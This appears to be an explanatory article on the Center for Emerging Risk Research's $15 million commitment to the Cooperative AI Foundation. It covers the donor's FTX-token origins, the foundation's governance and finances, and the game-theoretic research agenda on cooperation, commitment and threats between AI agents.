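# The Center for Emerging Risk Research's $15 Million Commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation

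## The donor, its money and the 2021 commitment

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity that funds research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cooperate with each other and with people. A single donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland, committed $15 million in May 2021 to set it up. A commentary in *Nature* carried the announcement on May 4, and CAIF put up a website that year with a short statement from CERR.

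The website still described the foundation as "forthcoming" and its five trustees as "prospective", so CERR made its promise before there was a charity to receive the money. It also called the $15 million an "initial" commitment, which left room for more. A commitment in this sense is a promise to donate up to a stated sum, often over several years, though some later press accounts treated the $15 million as cash already received.

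Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, people and institutions can find and keep to arrangements that leave all of them better off. Suppose two companies each let an AI system negotiate a contract. Each system may serve its own company faithfully, and the talks may still collapse because each holds out for more than the other will give or neither can trust the other's promises. Both companies then do worse than they would have under many deals they would have signed. Making each system more obedient to its owner does not help with this. The systems lack cooperative intelligence, the field's name for the skills an agent needs to achieve cooperation with others. CAIF's mission is to support research that improves those skills in advanced AI.

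In a three-sentence statement, CERR specified the amount, described its interest as research on how to improve "the quality of life of future generations", and endorsed the foundation's mission. The statement included no reason for choosing cooperation over the many other problems that affect future generations, and no mention of where CERR's money came from.

### A donor with three names

Ruairi Donnelly co-founded CERR in 2019, while he was working for two closely tied cryptocurrency businesses, the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. A Swiss business listing, business-monitor.ch's *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021), describes CERR as an association that studies technological risks and promotes research on AI, game theory, ethics, and peace and conflict, partly by making grants.

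The association renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the edit history of a wiki on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It still used that name in February 2023, when the press took an interest in it, and has since become Macroscopic Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website now credits the same $15 million commitment to Macroscopic.

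Effective altruism, the "EA" in the forum's name, is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how money or working time can do the most good. Some members take well-paid jobs so they can give away much of their pay. Many also think the welfare of people in the far future deserves much more attention than it gets. The founders of FTX and Alameda came out of this movement and said they were earning money to give it away.

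### Why cooperation between AI systems

"Quality of life of future generations" could describe the aim of almost any charity with a long view. The advice CERR was taking helps explain why it chose a narrower cause. *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, from the London research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), reported that some CLR staff were advising CERR and would begin making grant recommendations to CERR as they built up the capacity to do so. A year later, *CLR's Annual Report 2021* listed the advisory work among the plans CLR had carried out.

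CLR exists to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, involving so many beings or lasting so long that it would far exceed all the suffering in history so far. People who worry about s-risks think they are bad enough to deserve work even if they are unlikely. The group grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute, and took its present name in 2020. Its main priority for 2021 was cooperation and conflict in a world with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did.

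A donor who cares most about s-risks, the worst outcomes, has a reason to fund cooperative AI research on how AI systems reach agreements and keep them, even if every system does just what its owner wants. Powerful AI systems will probably act for different owners with different aims, and where those aims clash, the systems will have to bargain. Bargaining can fail even between very capable parties, for instance because they start with different beliefs about who would win a fight, or because each insists on a different fair-looking deal. Such failures have led to wars between states. Between AI systems far more powerful than any army, a failed negotiation or a threat carried out might do harm on an unprecedented scale.

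Someone who doesn't accept the premise about astronomical suffering, or has never heard of s-risks, might still fund the same research to prevent crashes between automated traders or to help governments settle disputes. This probably made the cause easier to present to a wide public, and CERR's statement does not contain the word "suffering". CLR followed communication guidelines that it had written with a staff member at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder in the same movement. Under these guidelines, people focused on s-risks should convey pessimistic views of the long-term future with nuance, consider stressing moral cooperation and uncertainty, and concentrate on practical questions where they could. The guidelines applied to CLR and not CERR, so they don't prove anything about how CERR chose its words, though they make the plainness of its statement less surprising.

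It is unclear how much CLR's advice influenced the commitment. The timing is consistent with influence, since CLR planned to start recommending grants in 2021 and CERR made its commitment that May, and the subject fits even better. But CLR's staff wrote in their review of 2020 that they needed to do more in-house research before scaling up grants on bargaining between AI systems, partly so that potential grantees would have an example of the work CLR valued. They had also found open application rounds "not to be very valuable so far". A $15 million promise a few months later, to a new foundation with its own board, seems quite different from that plan. The two can still be reconciled, because a foundation may spend slowly while a field develops, and CERR was free to consider other people's views as well.

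A better sign of CLR's influence is that its priorities have lasted. Its second focus area for 2021 was malevolence, the danger that cruel or power-hungry people, or AI systems with similar traits, come to shape the future. The EA Forum wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures*, last revised in April 2026, lists three current aims for the donor: reducing existential risks from conflict, with cooperative AI as the example; preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by "malevolent or fanatical actors"; and improving the welfare of AI systems. The first two cover both of CLR's old focus areas. The donor also names animal welfare among its causes in *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist.

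CERR in turn funded CLR. CLR's staff wrote at the end of 2020 that CERR had promised to contribute "roughly their 'fair share'" of the group's costs, and that this would not cover everything. CLR had a budget of $1.83 million for 2021 and reserves of $950,000. It estimated that CERR's commitments at the time would extend those reserves by less than a month, from 6.5 months to 7.3. CLR kept its own grant fund separate from CERR, and CLR remains on the list of CERR's past grantees.

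CLR was therefore advising an organisation that partly funded it. This did not necessarily distort its advice, since the two shared their aims from the start and CLR would not have gained financially from recommending CAIF, a third party. But it does mean that CLR's approval was not an independent check on CERR's judgment.

### How large a promise it was

Whether $15 million was a large or small share of CERR's assets depends heavily on the month. The EA Forum wiki listed four different figures for those assets in less than two years.

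| Date | Reported assets | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million | 33% |
| Late May 2021 | about $350 million, mostly illiquid | 4% |
| September 2021 | about $550 million, mostly illiquid | 3% |
| July 2022 | about $200 million | 8% |

The wiki cites CLR's review of 2020 for the $45 million, but that review gives no figure for CERR's assets. For 2021, the wiki's reference list includes a "Transparency" page that CERR published, which is probably the source of the larger sums. A wiki's edit history is less reliable than audited accounts, so the figures are best treated as orders of magnitude.

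CERR's assets grew nearly eightfold within about half a year and had grown twelvefold by September 2021, then lost almost two thirds of their value in ten months. Ordinary donations do not produce swings like that. CERR probably held most of its wealth in one or two assets whose prices moved sharply, and "illiquid" means that it could not have sold them quickly at their value on paper. When CERR made its commitment, it was promising about 4 percent of what it seemed to own, but a third of what it had seemed to own the previous winter.

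### The FTX tokens

On February 14, 2023, three months after FTX went bankrupt, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that much of the wealth had come from FTT, a digital token FTX issued for use on its exchange. According to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the story, FTX let early employees buy FTT at 5 cents, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly, by then FTX's chief of staff, asked the company to pay $562,000 of his salary in FTT, which came to 11.2 million tokens at the employee price. At his request, FTX sent the tokens to the Swiss charity as a grant. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

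The evidence for this account varies. The salary figure comes from Donnelly's lawyer. The charity's financial statements record the grant of tokens, and the account of the sales draws on both those statements and unnamed "people familiar with the matter." The most important claim here, that most of the charity's wealth came from those tokens, comes from the unnamed people, as relayed by CryptoPotato. It is plausible given how the assets moved, but nobody has published a document that supports it.

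Donnelly's lawyer, Jason P.W. Halperin of Mintz, replied to the newspaper. In *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Mintz's notice of the article, Halperin says that the tokens stood in for unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", that Donnelly had done nothing wrong, and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. CryptoPotato adds that, by Halperin's account, Donnelly had meant to give part of his income to charity since joining Alameda in 2017, and a colleague at the two firms had also donated FTT worth $30,000 to the same charity. No known finding by a court or an authority contradicts Halperin.

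Halperin's emphasis on wages matters legally. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that in December 2022 the managers of the bankrupt companies had announced that they would seek the return of money FTX had given to charities and political campaigns. A company's gift may be recoverable for its creditors, but a gift that an employee makes from earned pay is a different matter, even when the employer handles the transfer.

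Several outlets, including TechStory, later reported that the charity had made $150 million from its FTT. CryptoSlate gave that figure as the proceeds of the sales in one paragraph and as the charity's total assets in another. The arithmetic counts against the sales having raised that much. At the opening price of $1, the 11.2 million tokens were worth $11.2 million, which is twenty times what Donnelly gave up for them but less than a tenth of $150 million. The charity would have needed an average price of more than $13 a token to raise the full sum, and any tokens it sold early at around $1 would have raised the price it needed for the rest. The colleague's gift hardly changes this, since it added another 600,000 tokens if the $30,000 was a valuation at the employee price.

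The more careful summaries in Coinlive and CryptoPotato both give $150 million as the charity's total assets in early 2023, including about $30 million stuck on FTX. The figure therefore covers assets from all sources and is not a trading profit. The charity's profit on FTT is unknown beyond "millions". Since its reported assets were $550 million in 2021, its paper gains may at some point have been far larger than $150 million, and much of that value must have been lost before anyone could spend it.

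CAIF's connection to FTT is indirect. DigitalMoneyBox's *Former FTX Executive Accused of Fueling a Charity Through Discounted FTT Purchase*, a repost of a cryptocurrency news story, reports that the foundation "received $15 million" from CERR. This describes a commitment as a payment and suggests that the money went directly from the tokens to the foundation, though no published account has traced it dollar by dollar. If most of CERR's wealth did begin as FTT, then FTT most likely backed the May 2021 commitment too, but CERR had other investments by then, and money from different sources mixes in a charity's accounts.

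### The frozen account

When FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the charity became one of its larger creditors. The charity could not access about $30 million, a fifth of its assets, held in its FTX account. The newspaper's sources said Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for cents on the dollar. CryptoSlate reported instead that the charity had filed a motion to have the money released, and described Halperin's remarks as part of a court filing. Mintz presents those remarks as comments to the newspaper, so the report of a motion is less reliable.

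Neither the press accounts nor the later court records show whether Donnelly found a buyer. The court confirmed a plan for paying creditors in October 2024, and holders of claims were still selling them to investment firms in September 2026, but the docket entries that ElevenFlo reproduces list the sellers only as "Name on file" or with their names redacted. A sale in early 2023 would have locked in a loss of most of the $30 million for the donor, while a creditor who waited remained entitled to a share of whatever the plan paid out.

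FTX's bankruptcy estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure, two nonprofits with ties to the same movement, in May 2024 to recover money, according to PacerMonitor's docket page, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). No comparable suit against Polaris or Macroscopic appears to have followed.

A court came closest to testing Halperin's argument in another person's case. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee whom FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried had recruited, wanted $650,000 of bonus pay to go to a nonprofit called 1Day Sooner. The trust that collects money for FTX's creditors objected. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reports that the bankruptcy court in Delaware ruled for Rheingans-Yoo in January 2026 and that the trust gave notice of an appeal. According to Law360, the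 judge also held that the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and the trust faced sanctions. The ruling supports the general idea that pay belongs to the employee, who may direct it to a charity. It does not decide anything about Donnelly's tokens, which changed hands three years before the bankruptcy and within weeks were trading at twenty times the transfer price.

### The stake in Anthropic

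Besides holding tokens, CERR invested in Anthropic, the AI company that siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded in 2021. Dario Amodei was also on the list of prospective trustees for CAIF. The EA Forum wiki lists CERR as an investor in Anthropic's first two funding rounds but doesn't give the amount it invested in either. Jaan Tallinn led the Series A round, which raised $124 million, and Bankman-Fried led the Series B round, which raised $580 million.

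These shares are the most likely explanation for the donor's recovery. In early 2023 it had about $150 million, a fifth of which it could not access. It now describes itself on Idealist as a team of 14 that deploys "up to $100M annually" and expects to deploy significantly more. An organisation with $150 million and no new income could not sustain that for two years, and Anthropic's value is now many times what it was in 2021. This is an inference from outside the organisation, however, and donations or other investments may also have contributed.

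The $100 million is an upper limit that covers investments as well as grants. The EA Forum wiki lists about $30 million for grants alone in 2025, twice the whole commitment to CAIF. Besides CAIF and CLR, past recipients include the Institute for Law and AI and a New York University program on the minds and moral status of nonhumans. Cooperation between AI systems has stayed on the list throughout. In September 2021, four months after the promise to CAIF, CERR committed $3 million more to the subject, for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

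## How the foundation is governed and financed

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised CERR to make the $15 million commitment and supplied the people who set up the foundation. Three CLR staff members formed a transition team in 2021, and Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been a research fellow at CLR that year, joined them later. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* describes this team and lists the $15 million among the grants and investments that CERR made partly on CLR's recommendation. Ruairi Donnelly, CERR's co-founder, chaired CLR's board at the time.

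### From company to charity

CAIF was incorporated in England and Wales on June 30, 2021, as a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British charities. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can own part of it or draw a profit from it, and CERR holds no stake in CAIF despite having funded it. CERR is Swiss, but CAIF is sometimes mistakenly described as Swiss too, possibly because CERR's statement on the foundation's first website includes the words "We are a Swiss nonprofit".

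CAIF operated for more than seventeen months before it registered as a charity on December 12, 2022. In its first year it awarded £241,779 in grants with an average of two employees. Companies House's *Filing history for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)*, from the UK's company register, shows that CAIF appointed a new company secretary in November 2022, then filed a new statement of its objects, then amended its articles in early December. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, only accepts organisations whose purposes are all charitable in law, so CAIF probably rewrote its objects to qualify.

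A charity's objects limit what its trustees may spend money on, whoever donated it. The Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists two objects, as amended on November 17, 2022. The first is to advance education and research for the public benefit, "in particular (but not exclusively)" research on AI with a focus on cooperative intelligence. The second is to protect the public's safety and health by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI. These objects are broad enough to cover almost any AI safety project. Neither mentions s-risks or animal welfare, so if the donor wanted CAIF to fund work on those, the trustees would have to justify it as research or public safety.

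### What trustees and staff decide

The trustees of a charity like CAIF are also its company directors. They are legally responsible for the whole organisation and must act in its interests, even when a donor or an employer would prefer something else. CAIF's trustees are volunteers and took no pay or expenses in 2023 or 2024.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* describes how the trustees divide the work with staff. The trustees set the strategy, appoint the executives and fix their salaries, approve the main policies, and decide on any spending above £200,000. The executives run everything else. A committee that includes outside advisers recommends which grant applications to fund. The trustees make the final decision on grants above £50,000, and the executives decide on smaller ones.

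A year earlier, the threshold for grants was £200,000, four times as high, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*. Of the nine grant recipients CAIF lists for 2023, three received more than £200,000 and eight received more than £50,000. If each had a single grant, the executives could have approved six of the nine without the board under the old rule, but only one under the new rule. The lower threshold gives the board much closer control over who gets the money, which also makes the trustees' own interests more important.

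Hammond ran CAIF as acting executive director until 2023, when the chief operating officer left and the board reorganised the senior staff. David Norman became managing director that November, with Hammond as research director, and the two led CAIF jointly. In spring 2026 the board looked for a single chief executive because, according to the foundation's job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, society would integrate advanced AI agents much sooner than people had expected. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that the post had gone to Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, who was due to start in October.

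### The board since 2021

| Trustee | Post | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor, Johns Hopkins University | Since 2021; chair since May 15, 2025 |
| Allan Dafoe | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Since 2021; chair until May 14, 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | From 2021; off the register by May 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 2021 to March 1, 2025 |
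| Ruairi Donnelly | Co-founder of CERR | 2021 to June 6, 2025 |
| Audrey Tang | Cyber Ambassador, Taiwan | Since May 15, 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Grantmaking officer, Macroscopic Ventures | Since June 6, 2025 |
| Thore Graepel | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Since October 2, 2025 |

All five people on the 2021 list stayed on the board for more than three and a half years, and then most of the board turned over in about twelve months. CAIF gave no reasons in its accounts for the resignations of Amodei and Donnelly.

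Horvitz's position is less clear. Company data still listed him as a director in November 2025, and the foundation's website still lists him as a trustee. In May 2026, the charity register listed only five trustees: Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang (under the legal name Feng Tang) and Clifton. The register is the better guide because charities must keep it current, and the foundation's web page still has placeholder text in places.

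### Income and spending

CAIF changed its accounting year in 2022, so its accounts cover the year to June 2022, the six months to December 2022, and calendar years after that. The earliest figures below come from the accounts to December 2022 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2022).

| Period | Income | Of which donations | Spending | Of which grants | Reserves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2022 | £418,725 | £413,991 | £292,021 | £241,779 | £126,704 |
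| July to December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £2,423,939 | £91,509 | £12,750 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £1,948,409 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £2,360,012 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 | £2,720,897 |
| Total | £7,181,571 | £7,146,351 | £4,460,674 | £3,094,344 | |

The donations column appears to consist of the donor's money. The 2023 figure matches, to the pound, the instalment CAIF reports from Polaris. The 2024 figure is about $3.0 million at that year's exchange rate, the same as the instalment CAIF reports from Macroscopic. The 2022 tables do not name the donor, but CAIF has never announced any other large donor.

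About 69 percent of the spending went on grants. CAIF counts a grant in the year it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions, so the grants column includes some money that researchers received later. Most of the rest paid for staff and events. The average number of employees rose from two to six over the period, and staff cost £381,545 in 2024.

CAIF has raised money faster than it has spent it. It planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it received enough good proposals, and its open grant rounds that year awarded £657,000. It had set itself a minimum reserve of three months' running costs, about £150,000, and by December 2024 it held eighteen times that amount.

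CAIF kept all of this in cash and earned no interest on it in 2024. Its bank balance averaged nearly £3.8 million. At 4 percent, which was below the Bank of England's rate throughout that year, it would have earned around £150,000, more than half of what CAIF spent on its PhD fellowships. Since the charity has an investment policy on file, this seems a plain oversight, though one that would cost little to correct.

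### How much of the $15 million has arrived

CAIF had recorded £7.15 million in donations by the end of 2024, roughly $9 million at the exchange rates of each period, or 60 percent of the commitment. It had received nearly all of this money, since others owed it no more than about £41,000 at that point. The donor may have paid somewhat more, because CAIF also recorded £1.26 million under "accruals and deferred income", which can include donations paid early as well as grants CAIF had promised but not yet paid.

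The rest follows a schedule. CAIF described the 2023 instalment as part of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million, and the 2024 instalment as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. These are almost certainly the same commitment in two currencies. It is probably the remainder of the $15 million rather than new money, because CAIF had recorded about $3.5 million before 2023, and adding $11.4 million gives $14.9 million. If so, the instalments run from 2023 to 2026. Those for 2023 and 2024 came to about $5.4 million, so two more of $3 million each would complete the commitment. If the four years began in 2022 instead, about $3 million of the original $15 million would be unaccounted for. CAIF has not published the agreement, so the first reading is only the more likely one. CAIF has since filed its accounts for 2025.

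When FTX went bankrupt in late 2022, some of the donor's money was on its exchange. Weeks later, at the end of the year, CAIF was still waiting for nearly £2.3 million from the donor, which it had already counted as income. The money arrived in 2023.

CAIF classes all of its donations as unrestricted, which means the trustees may use them for anything within the charity's objects. But it records the instalments as income one year at a time, and its accounting policy would require it to record the whole sum at once if it were already entitled to the money and could expect to receive it. This suggests that the later payments depended on something, perhaps only on the date, perhaps on a yearly decision by the donor. The term "philanthropic endowment" on CAIF's website is misleading, because an endowment is capital that a charity keeps and invests, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history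 COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows no endowment income in any year.

Donations made up 99.5 percent of CAIF's income to the end of 2024, so it depends almost completely on its one donor. It spent nothing on fundraising over that period, and it has not signed up for Gift Aid, the tax relief that tops up gifts from British taxpayers. If the donor had stopped paying at the end of 2024, the reserves would have covered about nineteen months of spending at that year's rate, or almost four years if CAIF had made no new grants. Other funders are taking part in a $10 million call for proposals that CAIF announced in 2026, which provides more money for researchers but does not necessarily cover CAIF's own costs.

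The end of the payment schedule gives the donor more influence than any formal condition would. CAIF hired a chief executive in 2026 to set its direction for five years, and Hadfield said it was time to "accelerate and scale its efforts". If the instalments end in 2026, CAIF will need a new funding commitment to carry out those plans, and Macroscopic is the obvious funder to ask.

### Overlaps of interest

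The donor has had someone on the board from the start. Clifton, an employee of Macroscopic, joined on the day Donnelly left, so the seat appears to be reserved for the donor, although CAIF has published no rule that gives Macroscopic one. Clifton has one of five votes and cannot decide a matter alone. Clifton's roles conflict when CAIF asks for more money, because Clifton has a duty to CAIF as a trustee but works for the organisation deciding whether to pay. Clifton also knows the subject unusually well, having led CLR's research group on the causes of conflict and written on cooperative AI with Dafoe.

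CAIF states in its 2023 and 2024 accounts that it had no related-party transactions. UK charities must disclose these, which are broadly dealings with trustees, people close to them, or bodies they control. Yet in the same accounts CAIF reports receiving millions from an organisation that one of its trustees, Donnelly, had co-founded. Both statements can be true if Donnelly did not control the donor as the rules define control, and co-founding an organisation does not in itself give someone control of it. CAIF did not explain its reasoning, and a sentence naming the connection would have been more useful to readers than the denial alone. Its auditor, Griffin, checked whether the disclosures were complete and gave a clean opinion in both years. Griffin's office is also CAIF's registered address, and the firm declares that it is independent under the profession's ethical standard.

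Amodei's case is different because Amodei ran Anthropic, in which CERR had invested, and also helped oversee how CAIF spent CERR's donation. CAIF's lists of grant recipients for 2023 and 2024 don't include Anthropic or any other trustee's employer, so there is no sign of money going back to them. A subtler worry is that trustees could have used CAIF's policy work to benefit their employers. In 2024 CAIF took part in drafting the European Union's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI, which tells developers how to meet their legal duties. Its board then included the head of Anthropic, a Google DeepMind scientist and a senior Microsoft executive, and all three companies make such systems. However, CAIF pressed for the code to cover more risks, namely those that arise when many AI systems interact, and says the drafters accepted most of its additions. This makes it unlikely that the board was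 protecting its members' employers.

Anthropic and Microsoft no longer have anyone on the board, but two of the five trustees now work at Google DeepMind. A third, Clifton, works for the donor, so most of the trustees work for either the donor or one AI developer. Google DeepMind also partnered with CAIF on a research contest in 2023, and three of CAIF's seven listed advisers work there at least part-time. If both Google DeepMind trustees withdrew from a decision about the company, Hadfield, Tang and Clifton would make it.

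Conflicts among the advisers may be more common in practice, because the field is small and they work at universities that receive grants. Vincent Conitzer is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, which received £308,855 in 2023. Natasha Jaques is at the University of Washington, which received £410,129 over two years. These figures don't show that anyone helped to fund their own group, because CAIF's accounts list the universities but not the researchers, and CAIF first officially appointed advisers in 2024 or later.

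The field's small size is also the best argument for the current board. A charity that excluded everyone with ties to a developer or a grant recipient would lose many of the people able to judge the research, and would find it harder to get AI companies to use the results. According to *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025), Graepel co-wrote two papers that launched the field. Tang brings different experience, having helped build Taiwan's online platform for public participation in government, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*.

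The safeguards are harder to judge. The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists a conflict-of-interest policy for trustees among the policies CAIF has declared, but does not give its terms. Such policies normally require a trustee to declare an interest and leave the room for the vote. CAIF has not published a register of its trustees' interests or a record of who withdrew from which decision. It also had no induction or training for trustees in 2023 or 2024, and promised to have this in place before the new members arrived.

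## The research agenda on cooperation among AI systems

The ideas behind CAIF predate the foundation. In December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a new field of research. Allan Dafoe went on to chair CAIF's board, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind.

Dafoe and colleagues start with alignment, which means getting an AI system to want what its user wants. They call this "vertical" coordination because one party is in charge. If it succeeds completely, the user and the system share the same interests and have nothing to bargain over. But even complete success would not settle conflicts between users, such as two companies whose systems negotiate a contract. Dealings between parties who each have a claim to be heard are "horizontal" coordination. They depend on trust, bargaining and believable promises,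 which alignment research mostly ignores.

The 2021 commentary in *Nature* also claimed that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). This matters a great deal to a funder, because if cooperative intelligence did emerge that way, nobody would need to pay for it separately. Three of the six authors were also prospective trustees of CAIF, so they were arguing for work that their own charity would fund.

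The 2020 paper has some evidence for the claim. AI researchers had won their most famous victories in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and found that machine learning researchers gave 10 to 15 percent of their citations on multi-agent topics to games of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent among economists. The measure is rough and predates the spread of language models, which learn a good deal about bargaining and promises from human writing.

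### Four abilities

The paper groups the skills needed for cooperation into four categories: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each category after the first deals with failures that the earlier ones can't fix.

Understanding means predicting what others will do and working out what they want and believe. Suppose one researcher will work on only one problem, and a colleague would gladly work on anything as long as they work together. If the colleague doesn't know this, they may end up on separate projects, which neither wants.

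Parties that know each other's preferences can still fail to coordinate when several plans would work and everyone has to pick the same one. Communication solves this if they want the same thing, since no one gains by lying. When their interests conflict, each has a reason to bluff and to ignore what the others say. For example, two drivers heading straight at each other can still crash even if they talk, because each wants the other to swerve.

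Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a future action. A driver may let another car cross their lane only if that car is certain not to stop there. Institutions are the rules, norms and authorities that make such commitments possible or change what people gain by breaking them. Examples include the convention of driving on one side of the road and courts that enforce contracts.

### How a promise becomes a threat

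Commitment is both the most powerful and the most dangerous of the four abilities. Suppose companies A and B each have an AI agent using the same computer cluster. An agent cooperates by staying within its quota and defects by exceeding it. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A cooperates, B gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If A defects, B gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. B does better by defecting either way, and so does A. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Better understanding or more talk wouldn't help, since both agents already know all of this.

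Now suppose A makes a binding promise to cooperate if, and only if, B does. B can no longer get 5, because A won't cooperate with a defector. B must choose between 3 and 1, so B cooperates, and the total rises from 2 to 6. The promise must be conditional, because if A promised to cooperate whatever happened, B would defect and take the 5. A must also be able to see what B does and be unable to back out. Automatic contracts or tamper-proof hardware might make this possible for software.

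The same commitment mechanism can also enforce a threat, such as A telling B, "Give me 4, or I will make you lose 6, even though I will lose 1 myself." Without commitment, B can ignore the threat, because A would only lose by carrying it out after B refused. If A has committed, B must choose between losing 4 and losing 6, so the sensible choice is to give A the 4.

If B pays, 4 changes hands and nothing is destroyed. But B may refuse, either because it doubts that A is committed to the threat or because it has already committed never to give in. A then has to carry out the threat, and B loses 6 and A loses 1, which destroys 7 in total. B's policy of refusing works well if A learns of it before committing, because a threat would then bring A only a loss. If both sides commit before learning what the other has done, A is certain to carry out the threat.

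Threats can be profitable for A even if B refuses almost four times out of five. If B pays with probability *p*, A expects to gain 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above one fifth. Each of these profitable threats could still destroy up to 5.6 on average.

### Can the useful part be separated?

Research that makes AI agents better at cooperating may also make them better at coercion. This is known as the dual-use objection to cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that the risk is real and responds with a strategy of differential progress. It favours research that advances abilities likely to raise welfare in many settings faster than it advances abilities equally useful for deception or coercion.

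The 2020 paper suggests some candidates, including a commitment that takes effect only when everyone involved consents, like a legal contract. In the example, both companies would sign the agreement to cooperate, since it gives each of them 3 instead of 1, but B would never sign the threat. A tool that enforces only jointly signed agreements would therefore keep most of the benefit and block the extortion. Cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly change anyone's payoff, may also favour cooperation because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good.

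The separation is much harder for an agent's own skills. The ability to work out what others need or fear can help an agent cooperate with them or exploit them. To communicate honestly with a rival, an agent must recognise lies and sound believable, which are also skills a liar needs. Cooperation also often depends on threats, since contracts work partly because whoever breaks them can be punished. Differential progress therefore seems practical for rules and platforms, but doubtful for the general abilities of a model that anyone can use for any purpose. It is also hard to measure because, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation itself, the skills that make up cooperative intelligence still need a full definition.

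As a fallback, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that broad gains in cooperative ability do good overall even if coercive ability also grows, because gains in coercion tend to cancel out while gains in cooperation add up. The losses can cancel out when A extorts 4 from B, since B can learn to extort A in return, but two carried-out threats that each destroy 7 destroy 14 in total. Dafoe and colleagues concede that the argument is weaker for destructive coercion and rely on deterrence there, pointing to the restraint of nuclear powers. That offers little reassurance to a donor whose main concern is the worst outcomes, since a single failure of deterrence could cause one.

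Another gap in joint consent is that it protects only the people who sign. Two sellers would willingly sign an agreement to raise prices, and their customers would pay more. As AI systems get better at finding and keeping agreements, they may also get better at collusion, which is cooperation that harms people outside the agreement.

### Disagreement about what is fair

In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone can see which outcome counts as cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the donor's adviser, has worried more about cases where there are several good agreements and each side prefers a different one. CLR's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same textbook games as the 2020 paper, including Chicken. That game has two stable outcomes, and each of the two drivers prefers the one in which the other swerves.

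*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when the sides also disagree about fairness. Three of the paper's six authors worked at CLR, and a fourth was Dafoe. In its simplest game, two agents each choose one of two options. If both choose the first, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If their choices differ, they get nothing.

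An agent that cares about the total picks the first option, with payoffs of 4 and 1, because they add up to 5 rather than 4. An agent that cares about the worse-off side picks the second, with payoffs of 2 and 2, because the lower payoff is 2 rather than 1. A third standard multiplies the two payoffs and favors a fair coin toss that both agents can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average (a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either fixed option). All three principles are impartial, yet two agents that follow different ones can end up with nothing.

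The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the agents still cooperated. In the games with unequal bargains, results fell slightly when both agents had learned the same idea of fairness, and sharply when they had learned different ones. The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles and let it switch principles when its partner seemed to be following a different one. Coordination then failed only when the two lists had no principle in common.

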